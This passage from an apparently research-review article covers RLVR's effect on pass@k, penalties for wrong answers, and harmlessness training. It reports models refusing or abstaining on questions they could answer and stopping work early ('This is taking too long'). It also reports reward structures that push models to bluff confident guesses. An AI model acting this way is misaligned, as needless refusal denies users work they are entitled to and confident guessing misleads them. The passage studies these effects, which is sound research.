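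SFT on a stronger model's reasoning did raise the success rate at every number of attempts, so the base network could learn to solve more problems. Wu and colleagues compared SFT and RLVR more closely by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, once with SFT and once with a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the RLVR version solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, against 36.0% for the SFT version. With 256 attempts, the SFT version solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RLVR version 55.1%. SFT has an advantage here because its examples contain worked solutions, while RLVR can reinforce only what the model itself writes.

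### Lucky guesses and cut-off answers

Guessing can inflate pass@k on contest maths as well as on multiple-choice quizzes. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, 1,024 random guesses will include it 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore proposes counting an attempt as a success only when its reasoning is also correct. It reports that RLVR improves scores on this measure at every number of attempts.

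Yue and colleagues had already checked for guessing by reading solutions by hand. Among the 25 hardest school maths problems that each model solved, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 and the trained model to 23. On hard AIME problems, the counts were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained model. These samples are too small to establish how much guessing contributes on contest problems. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which are better evidence because a guessed program rarely passes a set of tests.

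Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tests whether the crossings are statistically reliable. To pass, a trained model must show good evidence of being ahead at some number of attempts and behind at a larger one. Only one of nine public RLVR models, four of which Yue and colleagues had used, passed, and it failed after correcting for multiple tests. This does not rule out crossings, because for ProRL, one of the nine, the test had only about a 14% chance of confirming a crossing of the estimated size.

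Limits on answer length also distort the comparison, since an attempt that runs out of tokens before answering counts as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR, another small RLVR model, ran out in 12.2% of attempts, and its starting model ran out in 30.6%. Their curves did not cross at that limit, but they did at about 32,000 tokens, and the crossing was statistically reliable.

Yang tested four models at the longer limit on 1,060 contest problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set. With many attempts, DeepScaleR and ProRL, both with 1.5 billion parameters, fell reliably behind their starting model, but the other two, with 7 billion parameters, did not. The smaller models' deficits with many attempts were less than their leads with few. ProRL was ahead by 11.4 points with one attempt and behind by 2.1 points with 128.

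As in the invented example, a few problems caused the whole deficit. ProRL never solved 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once, and without them ProRL stays ahead throughout. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On problems like the second, ProRL mostly repeated one wrong answer. A hint helped less than in Countdown. Even when given the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, ProRL reached the right answer in only 17% of attempts.

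A controlled experiment in the same paper most clearly distinguishes giving fewer different answers from solving fewer problems. Yang trained five copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, four with GRPO and one with SFT. On a set of 1,000 problems, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem over 256 attempts, while the GRPO copies gave about 4 and the SFT copy gave 8.6. On 3,000 other problems with up to 4,096 attempts each, all four GRPO copies fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts, though only one of these crossings passed the strict test. By the end, the GRPO copies had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the SFT copy had solved 24 more. The GRPO copies had lost more than three-quarters of the variety in their answers but less than 1% of the problems, so many of the missing answers must have been wrong.

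### Problems that only the trained model solves

ProRL (2025) challenged the pessimistic reading by training for longer. It periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty, so that the penalty did not hold the model to its original starting point, and it included puzzles on which the starting model did badly. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that prolonged training can extend what a model solves in domains where it initially struggles.

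*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with the ProRL paper, tested this claim question by question. With 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question, a second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside maths. Losses outnumbered gains in every model Wu and colleagues tested, although the margin was small for the largest models.

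Results varied widely between puzzles. On one hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time at the first attempt and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, so training had made the model much more reliable at a task it could already solve. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%. These tests can't prove that a solution is new. A language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so "could not solve" always means "did not solve in this many attempts".

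Chance can also create apparent gains. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 released RLVR models with their starting models, which could already reason at length. Yang scored each trained model on the problems its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's score on the problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. The difference did not exceed 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and maths problems. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five still counted as gains after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Nearly all the training was on maths, which made new physics solutions unlikely, but the maths results were similar.

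Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Some problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in RLVR. The total number of solvable problems still fell, because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the gains may be luck, since a problem with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt goes unsolved in 256 attempts 60% of the time. But when the researchers updated the model only on problems with no right answer in the current group of attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which luck does not explain as easily.

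Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. They trained an image classifier mostly on certain handwritten digits, then rewarded it for naming digits correctly. Rewarding it mainly on digits that were rare in the initial training improved pass@k at first, then reduced it as the classifier forgot the common ones. In language models, they found that training on a mixture of problems mainly improved performance on the easy ones, while the hard ones did most to extend what the model could solve. New solutions should therefore be easiest to see in unfamiliar domains, where the model has little to forget. Most of ProRL's gains were outside maths, which fits this pattern.

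*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Yinuo Liu, 2026) claims to settle with a theorem whether reinforcement can teach a model new strategies. It represents a model as a set of probabilities for choosing among fixed strategies, and these probabilities are the same for every problem. If each strategy is the only one that solves some problem, any change that raises average success must lower success on at least one problem, because making one strategy more likely makes another less likely. The proof is sound under that assumption, but it does not support Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", because the setup assumes from the start that the model cannot acquire new strategies. Liu also shows that the tradeoff disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

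All these experiments use fairly small open models and problems with known answers. AI models have since proved theorems that no one had proved before, so post-training does not rule out new results. But outsiders cannot tell what the correctness reward contributed without access to those models' base versions.

### Rewards that favour unsolved problems

If ordinary RLVR spends most of its updates on problems that a model can already solve, a developer can change how much each problem counts. One way is to train for pass@k, which counts a group of *k* answers as a success if any of them is right. When a model solves a problem with probability p, a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that amount. For k = 8, that multiplier is 7.5 when p is 1% and 0.06 when p is 50%. Making a fairly reliable solution more reliable therefore adds almost no reward, so there is less pressure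 to concentrate on it. But if every answer in a group is wrong, there is still nothing to reinforce.

Chen and colleagues' method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, does use those groups. It scores right answers +1 and wrong ones −1 without subtracting the group's average, so when all eight answers fail, training still makes them less likely and leaves more probability for untried ones. It then weights each problem by how much an improvement is likely to add to pass@16. In groups of eight, the weight is 6 for a problem with no right answers, about 2.1 for one, 0.7 for two and 0.2 for three. The method ignores problems with four or more. It also reduces the reward for right answers to 0.3, so training reinforces already common solutions even less.

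The table compares it with ordinary GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% | 9.9% | 63.3% |

The method kept most of GRPO's improvement on a single attempt and avoided its losses over many attempts. On two other benchmarks, its pass@256 roughly equalled the base model's, and its pass@1 was much higher. The large gain on AIME amounts to three problems out of 30. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the correct solutions to each problem differed, so the method may preserve the model's ability to solve problems but not its range of ways to solve each one.

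Stopping training early achieves part of the same effect without extra computation. In one of the ordinary RLVR runs, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should treat keeping rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones as separate tasks. It tests a method designed to keep the model able to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability.

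## Experiments that penalise wrong answers

The correctness rewards in RLVR usually give a wrong answer the same score as no answer, which is zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this trains models to guess when they are unsure. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know". Most of the tests on which developers compete use the same scoring, so a model that always guesses ranks above one that has the same knowledge but says when it is unsure. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

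One proposed remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests so that admitting doubt no longer lowers a model's rank. Other researchers have applied the same idea to training by deducting points for wrong answers. This removes the incentive to bluff, but also the incentive to try things that will probably fail, which is a large part of exploration.

### Abstention after correctness training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models decline to answer when they should. It used 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. In one, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model passed if it answered "I don't know", pointed out the missing detail or added a caveat.

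Copies of the Tulu 3 model from each training stage are public, so the researchers could measure how abstention changed during training. SFT and DPO made the model better at abstaining on most kinds of unanswerable question, though not on those with missing details. RLVR then made it worse at abstaining. Two models with additional training in step-by-step reasoning also abstained less than the models they were built from, by 24% on average, even on maths and science questions. Allowing one of them to reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

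Only one training recipe provides evidence about RLVR itself, because both reasoning models learned by imitating worked examples. Unanswerable questions also differ from hard ones, because no original idea is lost when a model asks for missing information, such as the dog's weight. A model that answers more readily is not necessarily more exploratory, since RLVR can make it answer every question but give the same answer each time a question is repeated.

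### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so a model that maximises its score should abstain unless its confidence is above that level. The last column of the table shows the average score for attempting an answer with a 5% chance of being correct.

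| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Average score for a 5% long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | +0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.90 |
| 2 | 67% | −1.85 |
| 5 | 83% | −4.70 |
| 10 | 91% | −9.45 |
| 20 | 95% | −18.95 |

With no penalty, the model should attempt the long shot, but it should decline if the penalty is above about 0.053, as it is when the penalty is 1. Yet if the attempts are independent and someone can check each one, 50 attempts will include at least one success about 92% of the time. With a penalty of 1, those 50 attempts would score −45 on average, even though the person would very probably end up with a working solution.

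The rule is right for a user who has to act on a single answer without checking it. For a user who can check, a wrong answer wastes only the time spent checking it. If that time is worth a hundredth of a right answer, λ should be 0.01 and the model should attempt anything with more than a 1% chance. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call training with this reward Reinforced Hesitation. They similarly suggest high penalties where mistakes do serious harm and low ones where exploration matters.

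### Training models to hesitate

Telling models about the penalty for wrong answers had little effect. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 the option of answering "I don't know" and told them that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. Models were more cautious on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100 points. At that penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

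The researchers then added the penalty to RLVR. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Two-thirds of the puzzles were easy, and the rest had more deeply nested statements. λ was almost the only difference between the copies.

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of λ = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and errors fell below 2%. At λ = 10, it abstained on more than 95% of the hard puzzles. According to the paper's main text, it abstained on every puzzle at λ = 20, although one figure caption mentions only that it answered less often.

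Even at λ = 20, a model could earn more reward by answering some puzzles than by always abstaining. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the λ = 10 model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers gets 0. The λ = 20 model had therefore missed a much better strategy that the same network could learn. The λ = 10 model may have nearly missed it too. About a quarter of the way through training, it was abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles, but this rate later fell to about 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the model was learning the limits of its ability.

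They repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of the MATH benchmark.

| Penalty λ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.25% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 removed about six wrong answers for every right answer lost. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed only one wrong answer for more than seven right answers lost. This trade still improved the model's score, since each wrong answer subtracted 10 points, but a user who can check answers would not want it.

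The model should have given some of the lost answers even under the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues list five logic puzzles on which the λ = 10 model was especially cautious. The model trained without a penalty solved three of them in 98–100% of attempts, well above the 91% threshold, yet the λ = 10 model abstained on them about 70–80% of the time. On one of these three, it followed the same reasoning as the unpenalised model but stopped one step short of the solution. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that the researchers read, the stated reason was effort, as in "This is taking too long". Penalties can thus make a model stop looking for an answer too early, as well as withhold doubtful answers at the end.

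Repeating a question recovers much of the accuracy lost to abstention. The λ = 1 model solved 77.5% of the logic puzzles at the first attempt. When the researchers repeated each question until the model answered, up to 64 times, it solved 92.5%, and only about 7% of its final answers were wrong. The model trained without a penalty reached about 88% by majority vote. So the penalised model could still solve most of the puzzles it had declined, and it could usually distinguish promising reasoning from poor reasoning. On MATH the gain was smaller, from 87.6% to 90.3%, slightly below the 91.05% that the unpenalised model reached by voting over 16 attempts. Repeating the question only works if the model's attempts differ, so it would not help if training also made every attempt alike.

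### How training gets stuck at abstaining

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain why a model can end up abstaining on everything. They give a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback such as abstaining. Under this reward, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above c. Shifted and rescaled, this is the same as giving 1 for success, −λ for an error and 0 for the fallback, with λ = c/(1 − c).

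The simplest test is a maze in which a small network can look for the goal or walk to a safe square that is easy to reach. With c = 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. With c = 0.3 or more, it soon went to the safe square every time and never reached the goal again. Only c = 0.2, which was close to the network's initial success rate, preserved some of both behaviours, but the network's success rate still soon stopped improving.

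Early in training most attempts fail, so falling back gets a higher average reward than trying, and the updates make the model fall back more often. Once it falls back almost every time, the updates become tiny, because ordinary policy gradients, the method behind RLVR, barely change the probability of rare outcomes. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has almost nothing pushing it to try again. Adding a reward for randomness did not stop the model from falling back almost every time.

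Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that penalising wrong answers can make a model refuse questions it can answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. The model's first token determined whether it answered or refused. Within ten updates, its median probability of answering 500 easy questions outside the training set fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

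In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, and the model went on answering the easy ones. So the penalties for failing on hard questions had also discouraged the model from answering easy ones, because the same parameters govern the decision to answer both, which the KL formula does not take into account.

Che and colleagues prove that a KL penalty's effect on the decision to answer weakens at the same rate as the reward's effect, which limits the penalty's value as a safeguard. Both effects are multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand.

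GRPO adds another distortion by dividing each score by the spread of scores in the group. If one of eight attempts is a wrong answer and the other seven abstain, the wrong answer gets a weight of −2.65 whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. A single right answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. When answers are this rare, the size of the penalty makes no difference, and the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer set λ = 9 to make the threshold 90%.

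Che and colleagues designed their mixture of questions to cause a collapse, and their model chose between two fixed tokens, so ordinary training may be less prone to collapse. Collapse can also be temporary. A 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained only once, stopped answering by the tenth update, stayed that way for about 6,000 more, and then recovered on most of the easy questions. Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 10 model was also temporarily cautious, which looks like a milder form of the same collapse.

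### An objective that keeps rare successes

Arora and colleagues avoid the trap by changing what training maximises. Their method, GracefulRL, replaces average reward with

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

A logarithm responds to proportional changes, so rare successes matter much more than they do for average reward. Suppose c is 0.4 and a model that nearly always abstains raises its success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 by abstaining slightly less. Its average reward rises by 0.0006, but the new objective rises by 0.42. In practice, the algorithm divides a fixed amount of credit among the successes in a group of attempts, so a lone success gets far more credit than each of thirty would. If no attempt succeeds, the model learns only to prefer abstaining to being wrong.

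The new logarithmic objective also leaves room for attempts that will probably fail. If a model's answers to a problem are right with probability p, the objective is highest when the model answers (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, or always if p is at least c. At c = 0.8 (λ = 4), a model following the threshold rule never attempts a problem it has a 5% chance of getting right, while the optimum under the logarithmic objective is to attempt it 21% of the time. Over 50 independent requests, that gives a 41% chance of at least one correct answer, compared with 92% for a model that always tries and zero for one that always abstains. Real training only approximates this optimum, because it estimates the probabilities from a few dozen attempts per problem.

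GracefulRL prevented the collapse. With c = 0.4, ordinary policy gradients made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem, while GracefulRL produced a model that solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%. On AIME problems, changing the trained Qwen3-4B-Base from its least cautious setting to its most cautious cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points.

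That loss is large relative to the number of problems solved. In the least cautious setting, 79.1% of answers were wrong, so it can't have solved more than 20.9% of the problems, and the cautious setting solved at least one-seventh fewer. Many of the lost successes were probably long shots. The trade is still excellent for a user who would otherwise have to check about four wrong answers for every right one. Arora and colleagues measured success only on single attempts, so their results do not show how the cautious setting would compare over hundreds of attempts, where base models overtook some RLVR models.

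Caution can also increase success when mistakes are irreversible. In Minesweeper, revealing a mine ends the game, and the fallback is to avoid mines without finishing the board. A model trained with no reward for the fallback won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. GracefulRL with c = 0.5 won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The model trained without the fallback reward made most of its errors late in the game, when a gamble was its only chance of a reward. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safe kept the model in positions where it could still win. The risky moves in this game were mostly bad ones, and a model that avoided them explored more of the board.

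### Choosing how often a model answers

GracefulRL lets users adjust a model's caution through the prompt, which would help someone who wants safe answers for one task and wild ideas for another. During training, each problem came with one of five instructions, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "avoid guessing", and c was higher for more cautious instructions. The model responded to these instructions on AIME and, to a lesser extent, on AbstentionBench, although it had trained only on maths.

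Mohamadi and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained one model on MATH with the value of λ in the prompt, and its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 for separately trained models. The single model behaved much like one trained on the average penalty. The two methods differ in both objective and instructions, so either difference could explain why GracefulRL did better.

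Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, found that even retraining may not give much control over how often a model answers. When they varied the reward for abstaining in TruthRL, a method that uses the λ = 1 reward, and retrained the model, the share of factual questions it answered barely changed. This conflicts with the wide range Mohamadi and colleagues obtained on MATH, though they used a different task and varied the penalty for errors instead.

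Zhang and colleagues also question whether models need to learn abstention. They compared TruthRL with a simpler approach in which the original model answers every question and a separate program withholds the lowest-confidence answers. When both methods declined the same share of questions, the original model had got about 84% of those questions wrong. This held when the program measured confidence by semantic entropy, which had performed poorly in Liu's tests. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain.

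They therefore trained models for accuracy alone and let the separate program decide when to abstain. At equal answer rates, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and the error rate was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. The improvement is modest, but the design suits exploration better because the model still produces answers that are likely to be wrong. A user who wants to see them can lower the threshold without retraining the model. However, accuracy training also affects variety, and a withheld answer may just repeat the one the model gives most often.

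### Hedged answers

All of these rewards score a tentative answer the same way as a confident one. Under the +1, 0, −λ reward, a wrong answer is penalised by λ even if the model labels it a guess. If a model assigns its only answer a 5% probability of being correct, it can protect its score only by not answering. A Brier score would let it offer the same answer at 5% confidence with almost no penalty.

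Developers could still discourage hedging by other means, such as human raters or reward models that mark down answers expressing doubt, but the evidence for this is thin. Mohamadi and colleagues state that RLHF can treat abstention as unhelpful but do not test this. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesise that rewards biased towards confident, definite answers may explain why longer reasoning did not improve abstention.

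If anything, their measurements of Tulu 3 suggest the opposite. Abstention, which they define to include answers with caveats, mostly improved during the preference stage, so preference training did not generally remove expressions of doubt from that model. But a rater could reward a model for pointing out that a question lacks a key fact and still mark down a tentative answer to an ordinary question. Proskurina and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised stated confidence in every comparison, which is consistent with a preference for confident answers but also with several other explanations. Showing raters the same answer with and without an expression of doubt would test the preference directly, but none of these studies did so.

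None of these experiments tested whether training a model to hedge makes it drop unusual ideas. AbstentionBench puts caveats and refusals in the same category, so it cannot distinguish a model that gives an uncertain idea with a caveat from one that withholds it. The training experiments mostly use problems with one correct answer, and a model earns the same reward whether it reaches that answer by a familiar method or a new one.

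## Tests of harmlessness training

Like penalties for wrong answers, a harmlessness reward gives a model a higher score for declining than for some of the answers it could give. To test whether this also narrows harmless writing, a developer could train two copies of one model, one with safety examples and the other with the same number of ordinary requests instead. The developer would then ask both copies for harmless stories, metaphors and research ideas, and compare how varied and original they are.

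There appear to be no published experiments that test whether harmlessness training on its own reduces novel output. Rios-Sialer describes making AI safe without making it homogenising as an understudied problem, but many researchers write as if the answer were known. Dhingra notes that many people attribute homogenisation to safety-driven post-training, citing Kirk and colleagues. But in their main experiment, Kirk and colleagues rewarded models for good summaries, not for refusals. Mohammadi likewise attributes the effect to debiasing in the paper's title, though the study tested all of post-training at once.

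Suitable pairs of models exist. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied how misbehaviour spreads after training on incorrect answers, and found similar results for the ordinary GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version that never had safety training. Researchers could have the same pair write coffee poems. The test would be imperfect because the developers also rewarded the helpful-only version for answering every request, so the two models differ in more than safety data.

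Several other experiments come close to testing whether safety training reduces output diversity. Janiak and colleagues measured diversity after training with a known amount of safety data, but had no copy of the model trained without it. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) varies the amount and finds that about 13,000 well-chosen safety examples can be as effective as at least 60,000. It presents using fewer examples as a way to limit damage to output diversity, but bases the comparison on safety and helpfulness scores. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that adding 50 safety examples to 10,000 list-style instructions kept a Llama model safe without making it worse at adopting the style.

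*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) describes a model trained only on feedback from a guard model, a program that scores answers for harm. The reward is |t − 0.5|, where t is the guard's score, so it is highest when the score clearly marks an answer as safe or harmful. A plainly harmful answer gets as much reward as a plainly safe one because a filter would catch it, so the training favors answers that are easy to filter. The paper tests how this reward affects helpfulness and harmfulness, but not variety.

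### Portraying villains

Fiction about bad people is an obvious place to look for any damage that harmlessness training does to creative work. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Each of 18 models (counting reasoning modes separately) received a profile and a scene and was told to play the part as an expert actor. An AI judge then looked for lapses from the character and rated the severity of each.

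Average scores fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness was enough to lower scores. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation.

Yi and colleagues' example of a bad performance fits this explanation only loosely. In the scene, two scheming rulers try to outwit each other. The best-scoring model, GLM-4.6, wrote a tense battle of wits, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with threats and shoving. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training may penalise deceptive language more heavily than aggression. But manipulation is also harder to write than shouting, for people as well as for models, which could also explain the difference.

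The scores for individual traits are also ambiguous. Characters lost more points on average for negative traits than for positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But paragons lost more points for "loyal" (3.43) than villains did for "cruel" (3.33), even though no safety rule discourages loyalty.

Yi and colleagues also argue that models known for strong safety training do disproportionately badly at playing villains. They cite Claude Opus 4.1, which ranks 16th on villains despite ranking near the top for general conversation. But they don't single out the two models below it, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, for safety. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 also lost more points than either Claude model when the roles changed from flawed but good characters to egoists. The study did not measure how much safety training any of the models had, or include a version of a model without it.

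The role-playing study *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, January 2026) does compare one model before and after a stage of training. The researchers wrote profiles of similar length and detail for 211 characters, about half of them immoral. All five open models they tested portrayed the immoral characters less well than the others, both in interviews and in longer stories with several characters. Whether a character was famous or newly invented made little difference. The interview score is partly suspect because, unlike the story score, it includes "toxicity control" as one of its five criteria, and an accurate portrayal of a vicious person might lose marks on it.

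The researchers then rewrote moral characters as immoral ones, which lowered story scores by up to 22 points. Rewriting immoral characters as moral ones raised scores by at most 3.5 points. Both changes go in the expected direction, so a character's morality itself seems to affect the score. The difference in size suggests that rewriting a profile in either direction also lowers the score somewhat.

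To test whether post-training contributes, Jun and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.1 after SFT with the same model after DPO.

| Story score | Moral, after SFT | Moral, after DPO | Immoral, after SFT | Immoral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to the character | 15.88 | 16.67 | 13.44 | 7.01 |
| Story quality | 32.45 | 46.08 | 26.66 | 39.95 |
| Average of all three criteria | 19.70 | 25.42 | 15.37 | 17.79 |

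DPO improved stories about immoral characters but made the characters much less faithful to their profiles. The average gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.3 points to 7.6 (the paper gives the first figure as 4.53, which doesn't match its averages). Later training with RLVR did not close the gap.

This is good evidence that preference training can weaken the portrayal of bad people, but weaker evidence that harmlessness rewards do so, because DPO trains a model toward whatever distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If raters liked pleasant characters more, DPO could produce the same result without any safety examples. More than half of the final gap also existed before DPO. Some of that may come from safety examples in SFT, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that some may come from immoral profiles being harder to portray.

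Both studies measure something close to what Dierking and colleagues call steerability, since the user specifies the character and the model has to follow the description. This doesn't directly measure novelty, because a model could portray Joffrey perfectly by copying villains from its training data, and a model that portrays him badly could still invent unusual heroes.

### Reasoning after safety training

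In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared one model with and without safety data, which is the right kind of comparison, but they tested reasoning rather than novelty. They started with s1.1-32B, a model already trained to reason at length, and fine-tuned copies on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one dataset, each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning. In the other, SafeChain, the reasoning was long and specific to the request. The table gives average accuracy on three maths and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

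| Model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With direct refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on direct refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The examples trained the model both to refuse and to think very briefly, and brief thinking alone would lower a model's accuracy on contest maths. Training a control copy on the same short reasoning followed by harmless answers would have separated the two effects. Such a control would be relevant to exploration too, because a model tries an approach, drops it and tries another during long reasoning. Huang and colleagues counted correct final answers, so their results don't show whether the model tried fewer approaches.

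Results from two other reasoning models weaken the case that the loss of accuracy comes from greater safety. Fine-tuning on reasoned refusals lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because the model became no safer, the fine-tuning must have reduced its accuracy in some other way. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only one point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost less because a related DeepSeek model had written the examples, so they resembled its own output. If so, developers could avoid much of the loss by changing how refusals are written.

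### What a harmlessness reward favours

According to the KL formula, harmlessness training should not change a model's coffee poems if every harmless poem earns the same reward. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, offer a way to check that condition. They trained 54 reward models, which score answers during RLHF, from small versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained a third only on people's judgements of helpfulness, a third only on judgements of harmlessness, and the rest on both.

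The condition does not hold for the harmless-only models. On the easy pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction-following, these models scored the better answer higher only 17.8% of the time, whereas random scoring would give about 50%. Training a language model on such a reward would change its answers to everyday requests, mostly for the worse. The answers would also become less varied if the reward favours common answers over rare ones, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not measure this. Dhingra cites a finding that reward models trained for safety give lower scores to non-standard dialects such as African American English. A language model trained on those scores would tend to lose some harmless variety.

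However, developers normally combine harmlessness and helpfulness judgements, and the combined reward models scored 88.4% on the same easy pairs, about the same as the helpful-only models. Adding helpfulness data removed the odd preference, at least on this test. The combined models did worse on other tests, and on average they made only 57–62% of the correct choices that at least one specialised model had made. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so larger ones may handle the combination better.

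Tanwar and Atanasova also found that harmless-only models beat helpful-only ones on tests where one answer looks good but fails to follow the instruction. On one such test, the harmless-only models scored 74.3% and the helpful-only models 23.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a model harder to fool. Another possible explanation is that harmless-only models tend to favour whichever answer looks less helpful, which would lead them to the right answer on these tests but the wrong one on ordinary pairs.

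### Over-refusal

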